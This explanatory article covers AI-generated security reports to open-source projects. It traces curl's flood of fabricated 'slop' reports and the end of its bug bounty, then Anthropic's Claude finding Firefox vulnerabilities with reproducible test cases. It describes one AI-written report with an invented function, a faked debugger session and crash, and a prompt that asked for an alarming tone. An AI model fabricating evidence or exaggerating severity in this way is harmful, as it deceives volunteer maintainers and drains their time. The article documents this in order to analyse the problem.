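# AI-written security reports: from false alarms to real bugs in Mozilla's Firefox

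## What a false security report costs a software project

A security report is a message to a software project about a flaw in its program that an attacker could use. Open-source projects, whose source code anyone may read, get such reports from strangers. A project's maintainers, programmers who are in many cases volunteers, review these reports and changes to the code. Since 2024, large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, have generated a growing share of the reports. Many of the early ones looked plausible but described flaws that did not exist, and maintainers call such reports "slop".

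In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, a post of 7 May 2026, three Firefox engineers mostly discuss the hundreds of real bugs that Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, had found with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic. But only a few months earlier, they wrote, open-source projects had known AI-generated reports mostly as "unwanted slop", which imposed an "asymmetric cost" on maintainers. Prompting a model to find a "problem" in some code takes little money, while responding to the resulting report takes a lot of time and money. This asymmetry follows from what a project has to do with each report it receives.

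### From report to advisory

On the morning of 8 October 2024, the antivirus company ESET sent Mozilla attack code that someone was already using against Firefox users. Within an hour, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes* (2024), a team of security, browser, compiler and platform engineers had assembled to reverse-engineer the code. They shipped a fix in 25 hours.

The attack exploited a use-after-free, one of a family of memory errors behind many serious browser bugs. Much of Firefox is written in C++, where a program must allocate each block of memory and free it when done. In a use-after-free, the program frees a block but later uses its old address, when the block may contain something else. An attacker can put malicious data there to make the browser run the attacker's code, as SecurityWeek explained in its coverage of this flaw. In a related error, called an out-of-bounds error,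 the program reads or writes past the end of a block.

Firefox uses a sandbox to keep code running inside the browser from controlling the whole computer. It loads web pages in content processes, which have few permissions, and leaves sensitive work to a more privileged parent process. In its advisory, Mozilla (2024) rated the flaw critical and said it allowed code execution in the content process. ESET's sample reached the user's computer because it was a full chain, in which each exploit enables the next. A sandbox escape is a flaw that lets code break out of a restricted process and take control of a more privileged one.

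Few reports arrive during an attack, but the rest go through the same stages more slowly. The reporter files the bug in Bugzilla, Mozilla's bug tracker, where it stays hidden from the public. The people doing triage then decide whether the report is true, whether it concerns security and how urgent it is. Under Mozilla's *Security/Firefox/Security Bug Life Cycle*, they check that they can reproduce the bug, go back to the reporter if they can't, rate its severity and bring in the engineers responsible for that part of the code. The engineer who takes on a severe bug should comment within three days. Mozilla aims to fix the most urgent class of bugs within two weeks and the next within six. Engineers and security staff also look for the same mistake elsewhere in the code.

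After testers have checked the fix, Mozilla publishes an advisory, a public notice of what was wrong and which versions are safe. The advisory carries a CVE, a public identifier that lets everyone else refer to the flaw; ESET's find became CVE-2024-9680. (Mozilla sometimes groups many bugs under one CVE, so the two counts can differ widely.)

Mozilla's *Fixing Security Bugs* asks developers to keep words such as "exploitable" out of their public notes on a change until users have the fix, because outsiders watch the code for hints of security flaws. This precaution is now much less useful. Mozilla now assumes in its *Security Bug Approval Process* that AI tools can work out the flaw from most patches, and it relies mainly on shipping fixes fast.

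The curl project does the same work with far fewer people. curl is a tool and library for transferring data over networks, used in cars, phones, televisions and servers. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has up to 30 billion installations. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes a security team of seven. One member typically answered a new report within the hour, and several then spent hours to days assessing it. If the flaw was real, they worked out a patch with the reporter, found the change that had introduced the flaw, wrote the advisory, reserved a CVE identifier and warned operating system makers about a week before release. curl now handles its less severe cases in public, but someone still has to assess each one.

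### Why maintainers read the bad ones

Projects had machine-made findings long before language models, mainly from fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until one makes it crash. Fuzzers often run a special build of the program made with AddressSanitizer, a tool that checks memory accesses as the program runs. If the program accesses memory it should not, such as a block it has already freed, AddressSanitizer stops it and reports a diagnosis. An engineer can then confirm that the error exists by running the same input and seeing the same crash. An input or small program that triggers a flaw like this is called a test case.

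A slop report gives the maintainer nothing to rerun, or comes with invented evidence. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), a study of why bug reports fail review, noted this pattern in AI-generated submissions. The maintainer then has to establish that the reported behavior does not happen, though the report may have taken only one prompt to produce. According to Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, ruling out a bug can require reconstructing unfamiliar code paths, finding out whether an attacker controls the input, checking versions and build settings, and trying any attack the reporter supplied.

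Skipping doubtful reports would save time, but some of them describe real flaws. If Mozilla had set aside ESET's message, the attacks would have gone on. Some reporters also set a deadline, commonly 60 or 90 days, after which they publish the flaw whether or not a fix exists. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*, counted six reports to curl that week, two of them clearly slop and one a real problem. People using AI tools had found all three of the vulnerabilities that curl was then waiting to publish, so rejecting every report that seemed to involve AI would have meant rejecting those too.

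Maintainers used to be able to screen reports quickly by how well they were written. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that a well-written report often went with careful analysis. The two went together because reports took work. In a talk covered by Brockmeier (2026) in *Open source security in spite of AI*, Stenberg said that people once had to spend a lot of time finding something to report, which kept the number of reports down. A model now produces the headings, technical vocabulary and alarmed tone whether or not anyone has looked at the code.

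*Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of how well a bug report's completeness still indicates that the bug is real. It examined 120,918 reports to 101 open-source projects between January 2024 and September 2026, and rated about 51% of those with AI involvement as highly complete, against 34% of the others. Within the same project and quarter, however, maintainers confirmed both groups at practically the same rate, counting only reports that had reached a verdict. AI help in reproducing the bug was associated with about 2.25 times the odds of confirmation, while AI help in writing the report was associated with no detectable change.

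These figures cover bug reports of all kinds, so they may not carry over exactly to security reports. Presentation still has some value as a clue, since highly complete reports did better than moderately complete ones across the whole collection. But it no longer separates careful reporters from careless ones well enough for anyone to skip reading the reports.

### The arithmetic of triage

If a report takes an average of h person-hours to triage and the project confirms a share p of its reports as vulnerabilities, then N reports take N × h person-hours and yield N × p real vulnerabilities. The project therefore spends an average of h/p person-hours on triage for each real vulnerability.

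Three hours is a reasonable value for h, if anything a low one. Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, wrote that every report to curl occupied three or four people, each for perhaps 30 minutes and sometimes up to three hours. That is 1.5 to 12 person-hours per report. With h = 3, a project that confirms 5% of its reports spends 60 hours on triage for every real vulnerability, and one that confirms 15% spends 20 hours. The numbers below are illustrative and don't describe an actual project.

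| Reports per week | Share confirmed | Triage hours per week | Real vulnerabilities per week | Triage hours per real vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 30 | 0.5 | 60 |
| 10 | 15% | 30 | 1.5 | 20 |
| 30 | 15% | 90 | 4.5 | 20 |

More accurate reports reduce the time maintainers spend per real bug, but not their total triage time. That total is N × h, the number of reports times the hours each takes to triage, so it does not depend on p, the share of reports that are real. If reports become three times as accurate and three times as numerous, weekly triage time rises from 30 hours to 90.

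Reports that turn out to be true also need work after triage. If the fix, testing and advisory take another ten hours per real vulnerability, also a made-up figure, the three rows of the table come to 35, 45 and 135 hours a week. On these assumptions, better reports add work even if the number of reports stays the same. The work is far more useful, but the same people have to do it. Stenberg wrote that some of his colleagues might have only three hours a week for curl, which is enough for one report at h = 3.

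Pesoli and colleagues built a fuller version of this model that measures cost in money. The cost of a validated finding is the cost of generating and checking all the candidate reports, divided by the number that prove genuine. Cheap models bring the generation cost close to zero, which leaves the hours of checking per report, h, times the hourly wage, divided by the confirmation rate, p. They assumed half an hour to two hours of checking per report, at $100 to $250 an hour. At a 5% confirmation rate, checking costs $1,000 to $10,000 for each real vulnerability. The range is wide because nobody has published good measurements of h. Pesoli and colleagues had no timesheets, and offered their inputs as a test of how much validation could matter.

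The sender's incentives are different, especially when a report can earn money. Bug bounty programmes pay outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. Mozilla's *Client Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $20,000 for a sandbox escape and up to $3,000 for many other serious flaws. If one in a hundred of a sender's reports earns $3,000, each report is worth $30 on average to the sender. That is too little to justify days of careful analysis, but it can be worthwhile for a few minutes of prompting, and the maintainers still have to deal with the 99 failed reports.

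A project can shift some of the burden to reporters. Under Mozilla's *Security Bug Bounty Program*, submitting too many invalid reports can get an account disabled or reduce the payment for valid ones. In March 2026, Mozilla began to require a simple, reproducible test case for any reward and to put reports without credible evidence much lower in the queue (*Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026*, 2026). Requiring a test case lowers h, since running one is quicker than refuting a written argument, but it does less to reduce the number of reports. Markovic (2026) reported in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that Google stopped accepting some reports to its open-source bounty in the autumn of 2026 after a surge of invalid AI submissions.

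### True, a vulnerability, severe

Maintainers have to decide whether a reported finding is true, whether it is a vulnerability, and how severe it is. The single share p does not show these three judgments separately.

Slop reports describe behavior that the code does not have. A working test case is usually enough to tell a real report from slop, at least when the flaw produces something visible like a crash.

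Many reports describe real bugs that are not vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker could use to do harm, and which bugs qualify depends on what the project promises its users. The curl project's disclosure policy excludes many real defects, including small memory leaks, transfers that never end, and flaws in test code or in experimental features that are off by default. If a malicious server can make curl crash but do nothing worse, the project will probably treat that as an ordinary bug too. It reasons that such a server can already stall or flood the user, and that applications should cope with a crash. So when a project confirms 5% of its reports as vulnerabilities, some of the other 95% were also accurate and led to repairs.

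Projects also differ in what they count as a security bug. Mozilla rates bugs that are far from harming anyone as sec-low, and gives a safe crash as an example. A similar crash can thus count as a security bug in Firefox and an ordinary bug in curl, so comparing the two projects' confirmation rates directly is risky.

Severity is a judgement of how much harm a flaw could do and how easily an attacker could exploit it. Mozilla uses sec-high for vulnerabilities that normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger. It reserves sec-critical for technically equivalent flaws that are already public or that attackers are known to be using. Sec-moderate covers flaws that would be sec-high if they didn't require the victim to take unusual and complicated steps. curl rates vulnerabilities from low to critical. In September 2025, Stenberg wrote that only two of the project's eighty or so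 confirmed vulnerabilities over roughly five years had rated above medium.

Mozilla's engineers generally rate a bug sec-high without trying to build a working attack. If AddressSanitizer reports a use-after-free or an out-of-bounds access, they assume a determined attacker could exploit it and rate it accordingly. They will overrate some bugs this way, but they are less likely to dismiss a dangerous one, and they can spend the time saved finding and fixing more bugs.

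## 2024 to January 2026: false AI reports and the end of curl's bounty

curl began paying for vulnerability reports in April 2019 through HackerOne, a company that passes outsiders' reports to software projects and handles the rewards. For about five years this worked well. Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, put the share of submissions that proved to be vulnerabilities at somewhat more than 15% in earlier years, and dated the decline from the second half of 2024.

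Stenberg's first public complaint about AI came earlier, in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, on 2 January 2024. He wrote that curl had by then received 415 reports through the bounty. It had confirmed 64 as vulnerabilities and classed another 77 as ordinary bugs or similar. The remaining 66% were neither, but bad reports had rarely wasted much of the team's time. They typically came from people who searched the code for suspicious patterns and sent in whatever they found. Maintainers could reject those quickly, but chatbot-written reports took longer.

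One of his examples was easy to dismiss. In autumn 2023, the day before curl was due to disclose a serious flaw, someone reported that the details had already leaked. The sender said they had used Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and the team soon saw that the report mixed up facts from older flaws.

The other example began on the morning of 28 December 2023, when a user with a decent reputation on HackerOne reported a buffer overflow, a kind of out-of-bounds write, in curl's WebSocket code. The report was in good English and proposed a fix. Stenberg read the code three times without finding the overflow and, nineteen minutes after his first reply, asked the sender where it was. The sender's answers contained more invented details, and Stenberg closed the report that afternoon.

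Stenberg had not yet seen a good security report made with AI, but he expected that to change, especially if people checked what the tools produced.

### Twice the reports, the same number of vulnerabilities

curl's *Project status dashboard* has yearly counts for the bounty. Its columns have no labels, but the numbers match the totals for reports, confirmed vulnerabilities and slop in Stenberg's posts.

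| Year | Reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Share confirmed | Marked as AI slop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 (from April) | 97 | 5 | 5.2% | – |
| 2020 | 60 | 6 | 10.0% | – |
| 2021 | 74 | 13 | 17.6% | – |
| 2022 | 81 | 23 | 28.4% | – |
| 2023 | 102 | 18 | 17.6% | 2 |
| 2024 | 86 | 11 | 12.8% | 6 |
| 2025 | 181 | 12 | 6.6% | 37 |
| 2026 (to 25 January) | 25 | 0 | 0% | 4 |

Between 2024 and 2025, the number of security reports curl received more than doubled, while confirmed vulnerabilities rose from 11 to 12. The confirmation rate fell because almost all the additional reports were wrong or described something less serious than a vulnerability.

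In July 2025, Stenberg put the rate at about 5% for the year so far, and he later wrote that it had dropped below 5%. The dashboard's figure for 2025 is higher. A run of real findings in December probably explains much of the difference, since curl had six vulnerabilities waiting for publication by the start of January.

The 2019 row shows why the confirmation rate alone can mislead. That was the bounty's first year, long before people could use chatbots to look for vulnerabilities, yet the rate was lower than in 2025. But if those early reports were as easy to see through as Stenberg remembers, they took far less effort to reject.

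The increase in reports came late in the bounty's life. Posting as bagder in the spring of 2025, Stenberg wrote that the bounty had received 520 reports in its first six years, that curl had marked only 11 of them as AI slop, and that no reports were open. By July curl was averaging about two reports a week, and one week that month brought eight. In his weekly email of 27 December 2025, Stenberg wrote that nine had arrived in the past week and that reporters now almost always used AI. One of the nine was a real vulnerability. Another was 736 lines long, when 20 would have been enough.

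In an email on 2 January 2026, Stenberg described the Christmas period as possibly the most intense of the year. On 16 January he wrote that the next burst had brought seven reports within sixteen hours. Some identified real bugs, which took the team a good while to deal with, but none was a vulnerability. Curl received 25 reports in the first 25 days of January, about twice the daily rate of 2025.

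Curl marked 37 reports as slop in 2025, or 20% of that year's total. In the slides for his February 2026 talk, Stenberg put the share at 30–70% of submissions but said the exact rate was hard to assess. The 20% covers reports that the team was willing to label, while Stenberg's estimate presumably includes those in which it only suspected AI.

### Anatomy of a false report

On 4 May 2025, the HackerOne user evilginx claimed in *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (2025) to have found a new way to attack curl. HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol that carries web pages, divides a connection into parallel streams. Evilginx claimed that a malicious server could send curl instructions that made streams 3 and 7 depend on each other. Following this loop would supposedly make curl corrupt its own memory and crash, and might let an attacker run code on the user's machine.

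The report seemed to contain everything a maintainer could want. It had a patch to make aioquic, a Python library for HTTP/3, send the loop. It also had a script for the malicious server, commands for starting the attack, and a session in the debugger GDB that ended in a crash in a function called `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame`. One of the processor's registers held `0x4141414141414141`, a value security researchers would recognise. The server script filled its streams with the letter A, which computers store as hexadecimal 41, so the value suggested that the attacker's data had spilled into a place where it could give the attacker control of the program.

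In the talk that Brockmeier covered, Stenberg explained that the function does not exist in curl. The debugger session was fake, and according to his slides, so were the register contents and the crash. The function's name was plausible because ngtcp2 is a real library that curl can use for HTTP/3, so a maintainer who did not recognise the name might search both projects before concluding that it was invented.

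The text also contains smaller signs of invention. The crash appears under the heading "Expected Output", so it is a prediction, not a record of a test. A comment in the server script gives the number of streams as 100, but the loop below it opens 50. The patch identifies two versions of a file as `1a2b3c4` and `d4e5f6a`. The version-control program git calculates such identifiers from a file's contents, and they normally look random, unlike these. A reader who already suspects the report can easily spot these details, but none of them would refute it. Running the attack without a crash wouldn't quite settle the matter either, because the tester might have made a mistake in the setup.

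Stenberg closed the report as "not applicable". He told the audience that he had been a little inexperienced with such reports and had spent "far too much time" on this one. According to Slashdot's *Curl Battles Wave of AI-Generated False Vulnerability Reports*, it was one of four AI-generated reports that week and the one that pushed him "over the limit". Purdy (2025) reported in *Open source project curl is sick of users submitting AI slop vulnerabilities* that another sender had pasted in the prompt along with the result. The prompt ended with an instruction to make the report sound alarming.

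### Declarations, bans and ridicule

Stenberg responded that month with two rules, in a post that Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. Anyone who reported a vulnerability had to say whether they had used AI to find the problem or write the report. Those who said yes could expect follow-up questions to test whether a person understood the claim. curl would also immediately ban anyone who sent what it judged to be slop. On 15 May, The New Stack reported, curl added the disclosure requirement to its contributor guidelines.

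The declaration soon stopped working. Stenberg said in his talk that reporters admitted to using AI in three or four reports, then stopped admitting it. This is not surprising, since an honest answer led to more questions and a false one had no consequences unless the team noticed. Even an honest answer would have done little to help the team judge whether a report was true, because some people with real findings use AI to translate or polish their English, as Stenberg had written in 2024.

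A banned user can simply open a new account. HackerOne also lowers a user's reputation score when a project closes a report as not applicable, but that matters only to people who have built up a reputation. Stenberg wrote in July that there seemed to be a thousand more senders for each one who left.

Stenberg had more faith in ridicule. His public list, *AI slop security reports submitted to curl* (bagder, 2025), had grown to 36 reports by November. In the file on curl's website about reporting vulnerabilities, the team threatened to "ban you and ridicule you in public" for wasting its time, as Michael Tsai noted on his blog. Stenberg said shaming worked to some degree, though not enough to stop the reports. It could only deter people who knew about the list and cared about their alias's reputation.

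In January 2026 one person who had sent a report told Stenberg that his public mockery had ruined their professional life. Stenberg thought this was exaggerated, because he knew the person only by an alias. But the conversation reminded him that the senders were often ordinary people who had been misled, and that some might be teenagers who had made a single mistake. He decided to keep ridiculing the worst reports, but with more restraint.

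The project also tried to remove some of what prompted false reports. Five of the 36 reports on the list have `strcpy` in their titles, a C function that copies text without checking that it fits. It is dangerous only when the surrounding code has not checked either. In December 2025 curl replaced its remaining uses of `strcpy` with a safer function, mainly to keep the size check and the copying together. Stenberg mentioned as a small bonus that chatbots could no longer report it, but he expected them to find something else to report. Many other reports claimed that an attacker could insert line breaks into the data curl sends, when only the person running curl could do so. The team added an explanation of this to its documentation.

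Readers had been suggesting since 2024 that curl charge a small deposit for each report and return it if the report was good. Stenberg rejected this several times because international payments and refunds would create work for the project, and the deposit would keep out some people with real findings.

### Ending the payments

Stenberg raised the possibility of dropping the rewards in July 2025. Patrick Monnerat (2025), a curl contributor who had earned $7,300 from the bounty, replied on the project's mailing list that curl should leave HackerOne because the platform advertised the bounties too much. Stenberg wanted the rest of the year to think it over.

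The argument for ending payments was that they attracted people who hoped to get lucky. curl paid about $500 for a low-severity flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one, and Stenberg believed this was why reporters called every flaw critical. By late 2024, curl had never confirmed a critical vulnerability through the programme.

On 14 January 2026 Stenberg proposed a change to curl's documentation that removed the bounty, and the payments ended on 31 January. Some users objected that this treated the symptoms of AI slop and not the cause, as Goodin (2026) reported in *Overrun with AI slop, cURL scraps bug bounties*. He answered that curl was a small project that could not change how people used their "slop machines", and that it had to protect its survival and its maintainers' mental health.

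In his farewell post, Stenberg said the bounty had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid more than $100,000 in rewards over its lifetime. The project's own data supports both numbers. The yearly counts in the table add up to 88, one more than he reported, and the dashboard lists $101,020 in rewards, including two $100 payments for flaws from 2018, before the HackerOne programme began. The Stack found only $16,300 on curl's HackerOne profile, probably because a separate fund, the Internet Bug Bounty, had paid curl's rewards for years.

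That works out at less than $1,200 per vulnerability, which is cheap by the security industry's standards, not counting the maintainers' time. Stenberg still considered the programme a success overall. By late 2024, its best contributor, Harry Sintonen, had earned rewards for 25 vulnerabilities, more than a third of all those rewarded. curl would stop paying people like Sintonen to discourage a much larger number of careless senders. Stenberg could only hope that the good researchers would keep reporting without the money.

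The first results were unclear. On 4 February Stenberg wrote that ending the bounty might not make much difference. On 12 February he wrote in an email that the number of reports had gone down, but that slop had already reached the new inbox and it was too early to draw conclusions. curl had also moved from HackerOne, a site full of bounty hunters, to GitHub's private reporting feature when it ended the bounty, so either change could have caused the drop. Later that month Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, called the switch to GitHub a mistake, and curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying for reports.

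All of these measures were meant to discourage people from sending bad reports, but they did little to help maintainers check reports faster.

### Complaints from other projects

Larson (2024), in *Slop security reports for open source*, described the same trend eleven months after Stenberg's first post. Seth Larson is the security developer-in-residence at the Python Software Foundation and helps triage security reports for several open-source projects. He blamed language models, scanning tools that raise false alarms, and reporters who do not think critically about the results. ITPro's *AI 'slop security reports' are driving open source maintainers mad* quotes him as saying that the reports look legitimate at first and so take time to refute. He thought maintainers should treat them as if the senders meant harm.

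Larson also said the problem was hard to see from outside because the reports were spread over many projects and maintainers usually keep security reports confidential, which discourages them from comparing notes, according to TechRadar's *Open source software users are being hit by AI-written junk bug reports*. He doubted that many technical solutions could work at scale, according to IT Brew's *Devs warn AI-generated, inaccurate bug reports are slamming open-source projects* (2025).

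Larson's account includes no counts, and neither do most of the others. Stenberg said that many projects contacted him with the same complaint after he began speaking about it. At his talk in February 2026, an audience member said such reports had increased by 600% at a project that had never offered a bounty. This was a single remark without a baseline, so the increase could have been from one report a month to seven.

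HackerOne gave curl figures for similar open-source programmes that also paid bounties, including those of Ruby, Node and Rails. Over the four quarters before January 2026, the number of reports to curl rose sharply, while the numbers for the other programmes stayed mostly flat or declined slightly. Slop was widespread, but curl received an unusual amount of it, so its figures are a poor guide to how much work slop created for an average project. Stenberg did not know why curl was hit harder.

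### AI findings that were worth having

In May 2025, Stenberg wrote that curl had never received a valid security report made with AI help. On 11 August, the team behind Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for vulnerabilities, reported a real flaw in curl. Stenberg (2025) wrote in *A new breed of analyzers* that this was the first report to the project that seemed to have used AI to find a security problem accurately.

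In September, security researcher Joshua Rogers reported a flaw in curl's support for an old login method. The finding was correct, but another bug had kept that code from working, so no attacker could reach it. curl removed the feature. Rogers then sent a list of more than two hundred other suspected problems, found mostly with ZeroPath, an AI-powered code analyser. Two more lists followed, with 47 and 158 entries. Stanislav Fort of the security company Aisle, which has its own AI system, sent about twenty suspected issues and reported a real vulnerability.

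curl was not an easy target. The project already ran several conventional code analysers and continuous fuzzing, and it fixed everything they reported. The new tools still found mistakes. One was a memory leak that had been in plain sight for over a decade. Another was in the code for TFTP, a simple file-transfer protocol. curl did not check that each packet came from the server it had first contacted, so someone else on the network could have slipped in false data. The tools could also examine code without first building the program. This matters for curl because users can build it in countless combinations, and a conventional analyser only sees the parts included in a particular build.

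By 17 October the team had worked through all 809 issues from ZeroPath and Aisle and fixed about 15% of them, or roughly 120, according to an email Stenberg sent that day. The total seems to have kept growing, since Stenberg wrote in his review of 2025 that such tools had helped fix several hundred bugs. Most were ordinary bugs, but the three vulnerabilities that curl had pending in mid-December also came from AI tools.

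The lists' 15% success rate was lower than the bounty's. In the bounty's first five and a half years, 15% of the reports were vulnerabilities and another 19% were legitimate bugs, about a third in total. Yet Stenberg was delighted with the lists, while the bounty reports exhausted him.

Part of the reason is that "not fixed" meant something different. Few of the listed issues were completely false. Many were minor points that the team disagreed with or did not think worth changing.

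The larger difference was probably the time each item took. Stenberg and a colleague, Stefan Eissing, went through the first two hundred issues in "a couple of days". If that means two people working twelve hours a day for two days, they spent about 15 person-minutes on each issue, including the fixes. A bounty report took between 1.5 and 12 person-hours by Stenberg's estimate. The entries he published from the lists are short and typically name the file and lines, quote the code and explain the fault. They don't come with an invented attack or a sender who argues for a critical rating. In the earlier arithmetic, the lists had a much lower h, which made up for a modest p.

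### Were people to blame, or AI?

Stenberg wrote in his email of 6 February 2026 that the slop was primarily caused by how people used AI, and that others could use the same technology to do good. He thought some of the people sending it wanted the money, while others believed that a chatbot could find vulnerabilities for them and that they were helping.

The events of autumn 2025 partly support him. In those months, curl received excellent findings from some people who used AI and nonsense from others. But Rogers and Fort had better tools as well as more skill. They used systems built for analysing code, while many of the people who sent nonsense seem to have pasted the output of a general chatbot. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference came from skill and how much from the tools.

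Careless reports were also common before AI. About two thirds of the bounty's submissions up to the end of 2023 were neither vulnerabilities nor bugs. In 2025, Stenberg also complained about a growing amount of "human slop", which he could not tell apart from AI slop by its effects.

In 2025, curl confirmed 12 of the 144 reports it did not mark as slop, or about 8%. This is still well below the 13% of 2024, so the obvious slop explains only a small part of the fall. How much more AI explains depends on how many of the other reports also came from chatbots. If slop made up 70% of all submissions, the top of Stenberg's range, then 12 of the remaining 54 were vulnerabilities, or 22%. That would be better than in any year except 2022, and slop would account for the whole decline. If it made up 30%, the figure would be about 9%, and something else must have got worse as well. (Both calculations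 assume that none of the confirmed reports was slop.) Stenberg's range is too wide to decide between these possibilities.

Money explains the flood of false reports less well than Stenberg sometimes suggested. curl had paid bounties since 2019, but the flood came only in 2025, when AI had made convincing reports almost effortless to produce. Ruby, Node and Rails paid bounties without a comparable flood, and the project with the 600% increase paid nothing. The rewards may well have made things worse at curl, as some senders were clearly after them, but an incentive that stayed much the same for years cannot by itself explain a sudden change. Slop had largely stopped at curl by April 2026, as Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), but by then the tools had improved and the payments had ended, so the decline does not settle how much money mattered.

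curl's experience with pull requests, which are proposed changes to its code, suggests another factor. Other projects complained of AI slop there too, but curl did not have that problem, although anyone can send it a pull request. Stenberg credited automation. Around 200 automated jobs build and test each proposed change, and the maintainers need not spend any time on it until those jobs succeed. A security report had no such filter and went straight to a person.

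## February and March 2026: Mozilla receives AI reports with working test cases

In early 2026 Anthropic began sending Mozilla AI-generated reports with test cases that Mozilla could run to check the reports. Anthropic had started the work because it wanted a harder way to test its models.

### From old flaws to new ones

By late 2025, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was close to solving every task in CyberGym, a benchmark that measures whether a language model can reproduce known vulnerabilities. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote that they wanted a more realistic test with more of the complex flaws found in web browsers. They chose Firefox because it is complicated and one of the best-tested open-source projects. Anthropic's models had already found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in other open-source software,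 and Firefox would be a harder target. Browser flaws are also unusually dangerous, because hundreds of millions of people use Firefox to open untrusted pages.

The team first collected Firefox CVEs from earlier years and asked a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, to find the same flaws in old versions of the code. It reproduced a high percentage of them, though the team gave no figure. Some of those CVEs might have been in the model's training data, so it could have reproduced them without finding the flaws independently.

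The team then searched the current version of Firefox for unreported flaws, which the AI could not have remembered. They began with the JavaScript engine, which runs the programs embedded in web pages. It can be analysed separately from the rest of the browser, and it constantly handles untrusted code.

After twenty minutes, Claude reported a use-after-free bug. One Anthropic researcher reproduced it in a separate virtual machine with the latest Firefox release, then passed it to two colleagues, who also confirmed it. The team then filed a report in Bugzilla, with a description of the flaw and a proposed fix that Claude had written and the researchers had checked.

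Probably few of the people who sent slop to curl took this much care. But three people could not check findings as fast as Claude produced them. By the time they filed the first report, Claude had found another fifty distinct inputs that crashed the program.

The sources disagree slightly about when the two-week search took place. The Wall Street Journal put it in January, according to Slashdot's *How Anthropic's Claude Helped Mozilla Improve Firefox's Security*, while an Anthropic chart dates the vulnerabilities to February. Mozilla also wrote that it received the first set in February. Most of the fixes shipped in Firefox 148 on 24 February, which means much of the work must have been finished well before the end of the month.

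### Why Mozilla asked for unchecked reports

Mozilla's developers soon wrote back that the first bug was serious and asked for a call. According to the Journal, Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead said, "What else do you have? Send us more." Anthropic shared a few more findings that its researchers had checked by hand. Mozilla then encouraged the team to submit everything in bulk without validating each finding, even when it was unclear whether a crash mattered for security.

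This seems odd given curl's experience, since Stenberg had been trying to keep out unchecked AI output. In *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*, Mozilla acknowledged that AI-assisted reports had a mixed record and that scepticism about them was "earned". It explained that Anthropic's reports were different because they included minimal test cases, which let Mozilla's security team quickly reproduce each issue.

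"Without validation" therefore had a narrower meaning than it would have had at curl, because although no person at Anthropic had confirmed these findings, they were inputs that had already crashed the program. Ben Asher and colleagues credited the discoveries partly to what they call task verifiers, trusted tools that let a model check whether its attempt has worked. A model with such a tool can discard a wrong idea and try another before anyone sees a report. This isn't possible for a chatbot that has only read the code, or for a sender who just pastes the chatbot's answer into a form.

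Mozilla could then repeat the test on its own machines. A Mozilla employee posting on Hacker News as mozdeco wrote that this made the new method so valuable, because reports that analyse the code without a working demonstration take a lot of time to triage and are often wrong. Mozdeco had seen the same problem with conventional static analysers, which look for mistakes without running the program.

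A test case reduces h, the person-hours needed to triage each report in the earlier arithmetic. Anthropic sent 112 reports over about two weeks, more than curl's bounty received in any full year before 2025. Triaging them would have taken 336 person-hours at three hours each, or about two months of full-time work for one person, compared with 56 person-hours at half an hour each. Mozilla has not published the actual figure, and half an hour is a guess at the time needed to run a prepared file and read the result. A reduction of roughly that size would explain why Mozilla preferred receiving the whole batch to waiting for Anthropic's researchers to work through it.

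A test case also reduces the time lost to a wrong report. If the supplied file does not crash the browser, the engineer has lost a few minutes and can ask the sender for a better one. The engineer does not have to read the code three times looking for an overflow, as Stenberg did in December 2023.

Mozilla also had the advantage of dealing with one known sender, so it could explain which kinds of crash it cared about. Ben Asher and colleagues wrote that these explanations helped them adjust what they submitted. curl, by contrast, received reports from a changing crowd of aliases, and advice to one sender didn't improve the next one's report.

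Mozilla also had far more people than curl. Grinstead called the reports "a large influx" in Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* and said Mozilla had mobilised much as it would for a security incident. It brought in several engineering teams to check the findings and write fixes. A project as small as curl could not have done this, even if every report had been excellent.

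Anthropic treated the bulk submission as needing Mozilla's agreement. According to SC Media's *Mozilla fixes 22 Firefox vulnerabilities discovered by Anthropic’s Claude AI*, the company does not send a project large numbers of reports without first reaching an agreement with its maintainers. Its disclosure policy, published the same day as the Firefox results, provides for human review and clear labelling of AI findings. In its earlier search of open-source projects, Anthropic had validated every bug extensively before reporting it, and had concentrated on memory corruption because such bugs are relatively easy to validate.

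### 112 reports, 22 vulnerabilities

By the end, Claude had scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files. Mozilla issued 22 CVEs for vulnerabilities among the 112 reports and described the remaining 90 as other bugs. Its advisory for Firefox 148 (Mozilla (2026)) credits each of the 22 vulnerabilities to Anthropic's researchers "using Claude" and lists its severity.

| Outcome | Reports | Share of all reports |
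|---|---|---|
| Submitted by Anthropic | 112 | 100% |
| Real bugs, by Mozilla's count | 112 | 100% |
| Vulnerabilities | 22 | 20% |
| – rated high | 14 | 13% |
| – rated moderate | 7 | 6% |
| – rated low | 1 | 1% |
| Other bugs | 90 | 80% |

The 22 vulnerabilities and 90 other bugs add up to the 112 reports, so Mozilla seems to have counted every report as a real bug. That is a strong result for a batch mostly sent without human checks. The true accuracy may be slightly lower, because Anthropic counted only "unique" reports and neither company said how many duplicates or mistakes, if any, it had set aside. By early March, Mozilla had fixed most, but not all, of the 90 other bugs. Outsiders can check the 22 vulnerabilities in the advisory, but the other bugs have no comparable public list.

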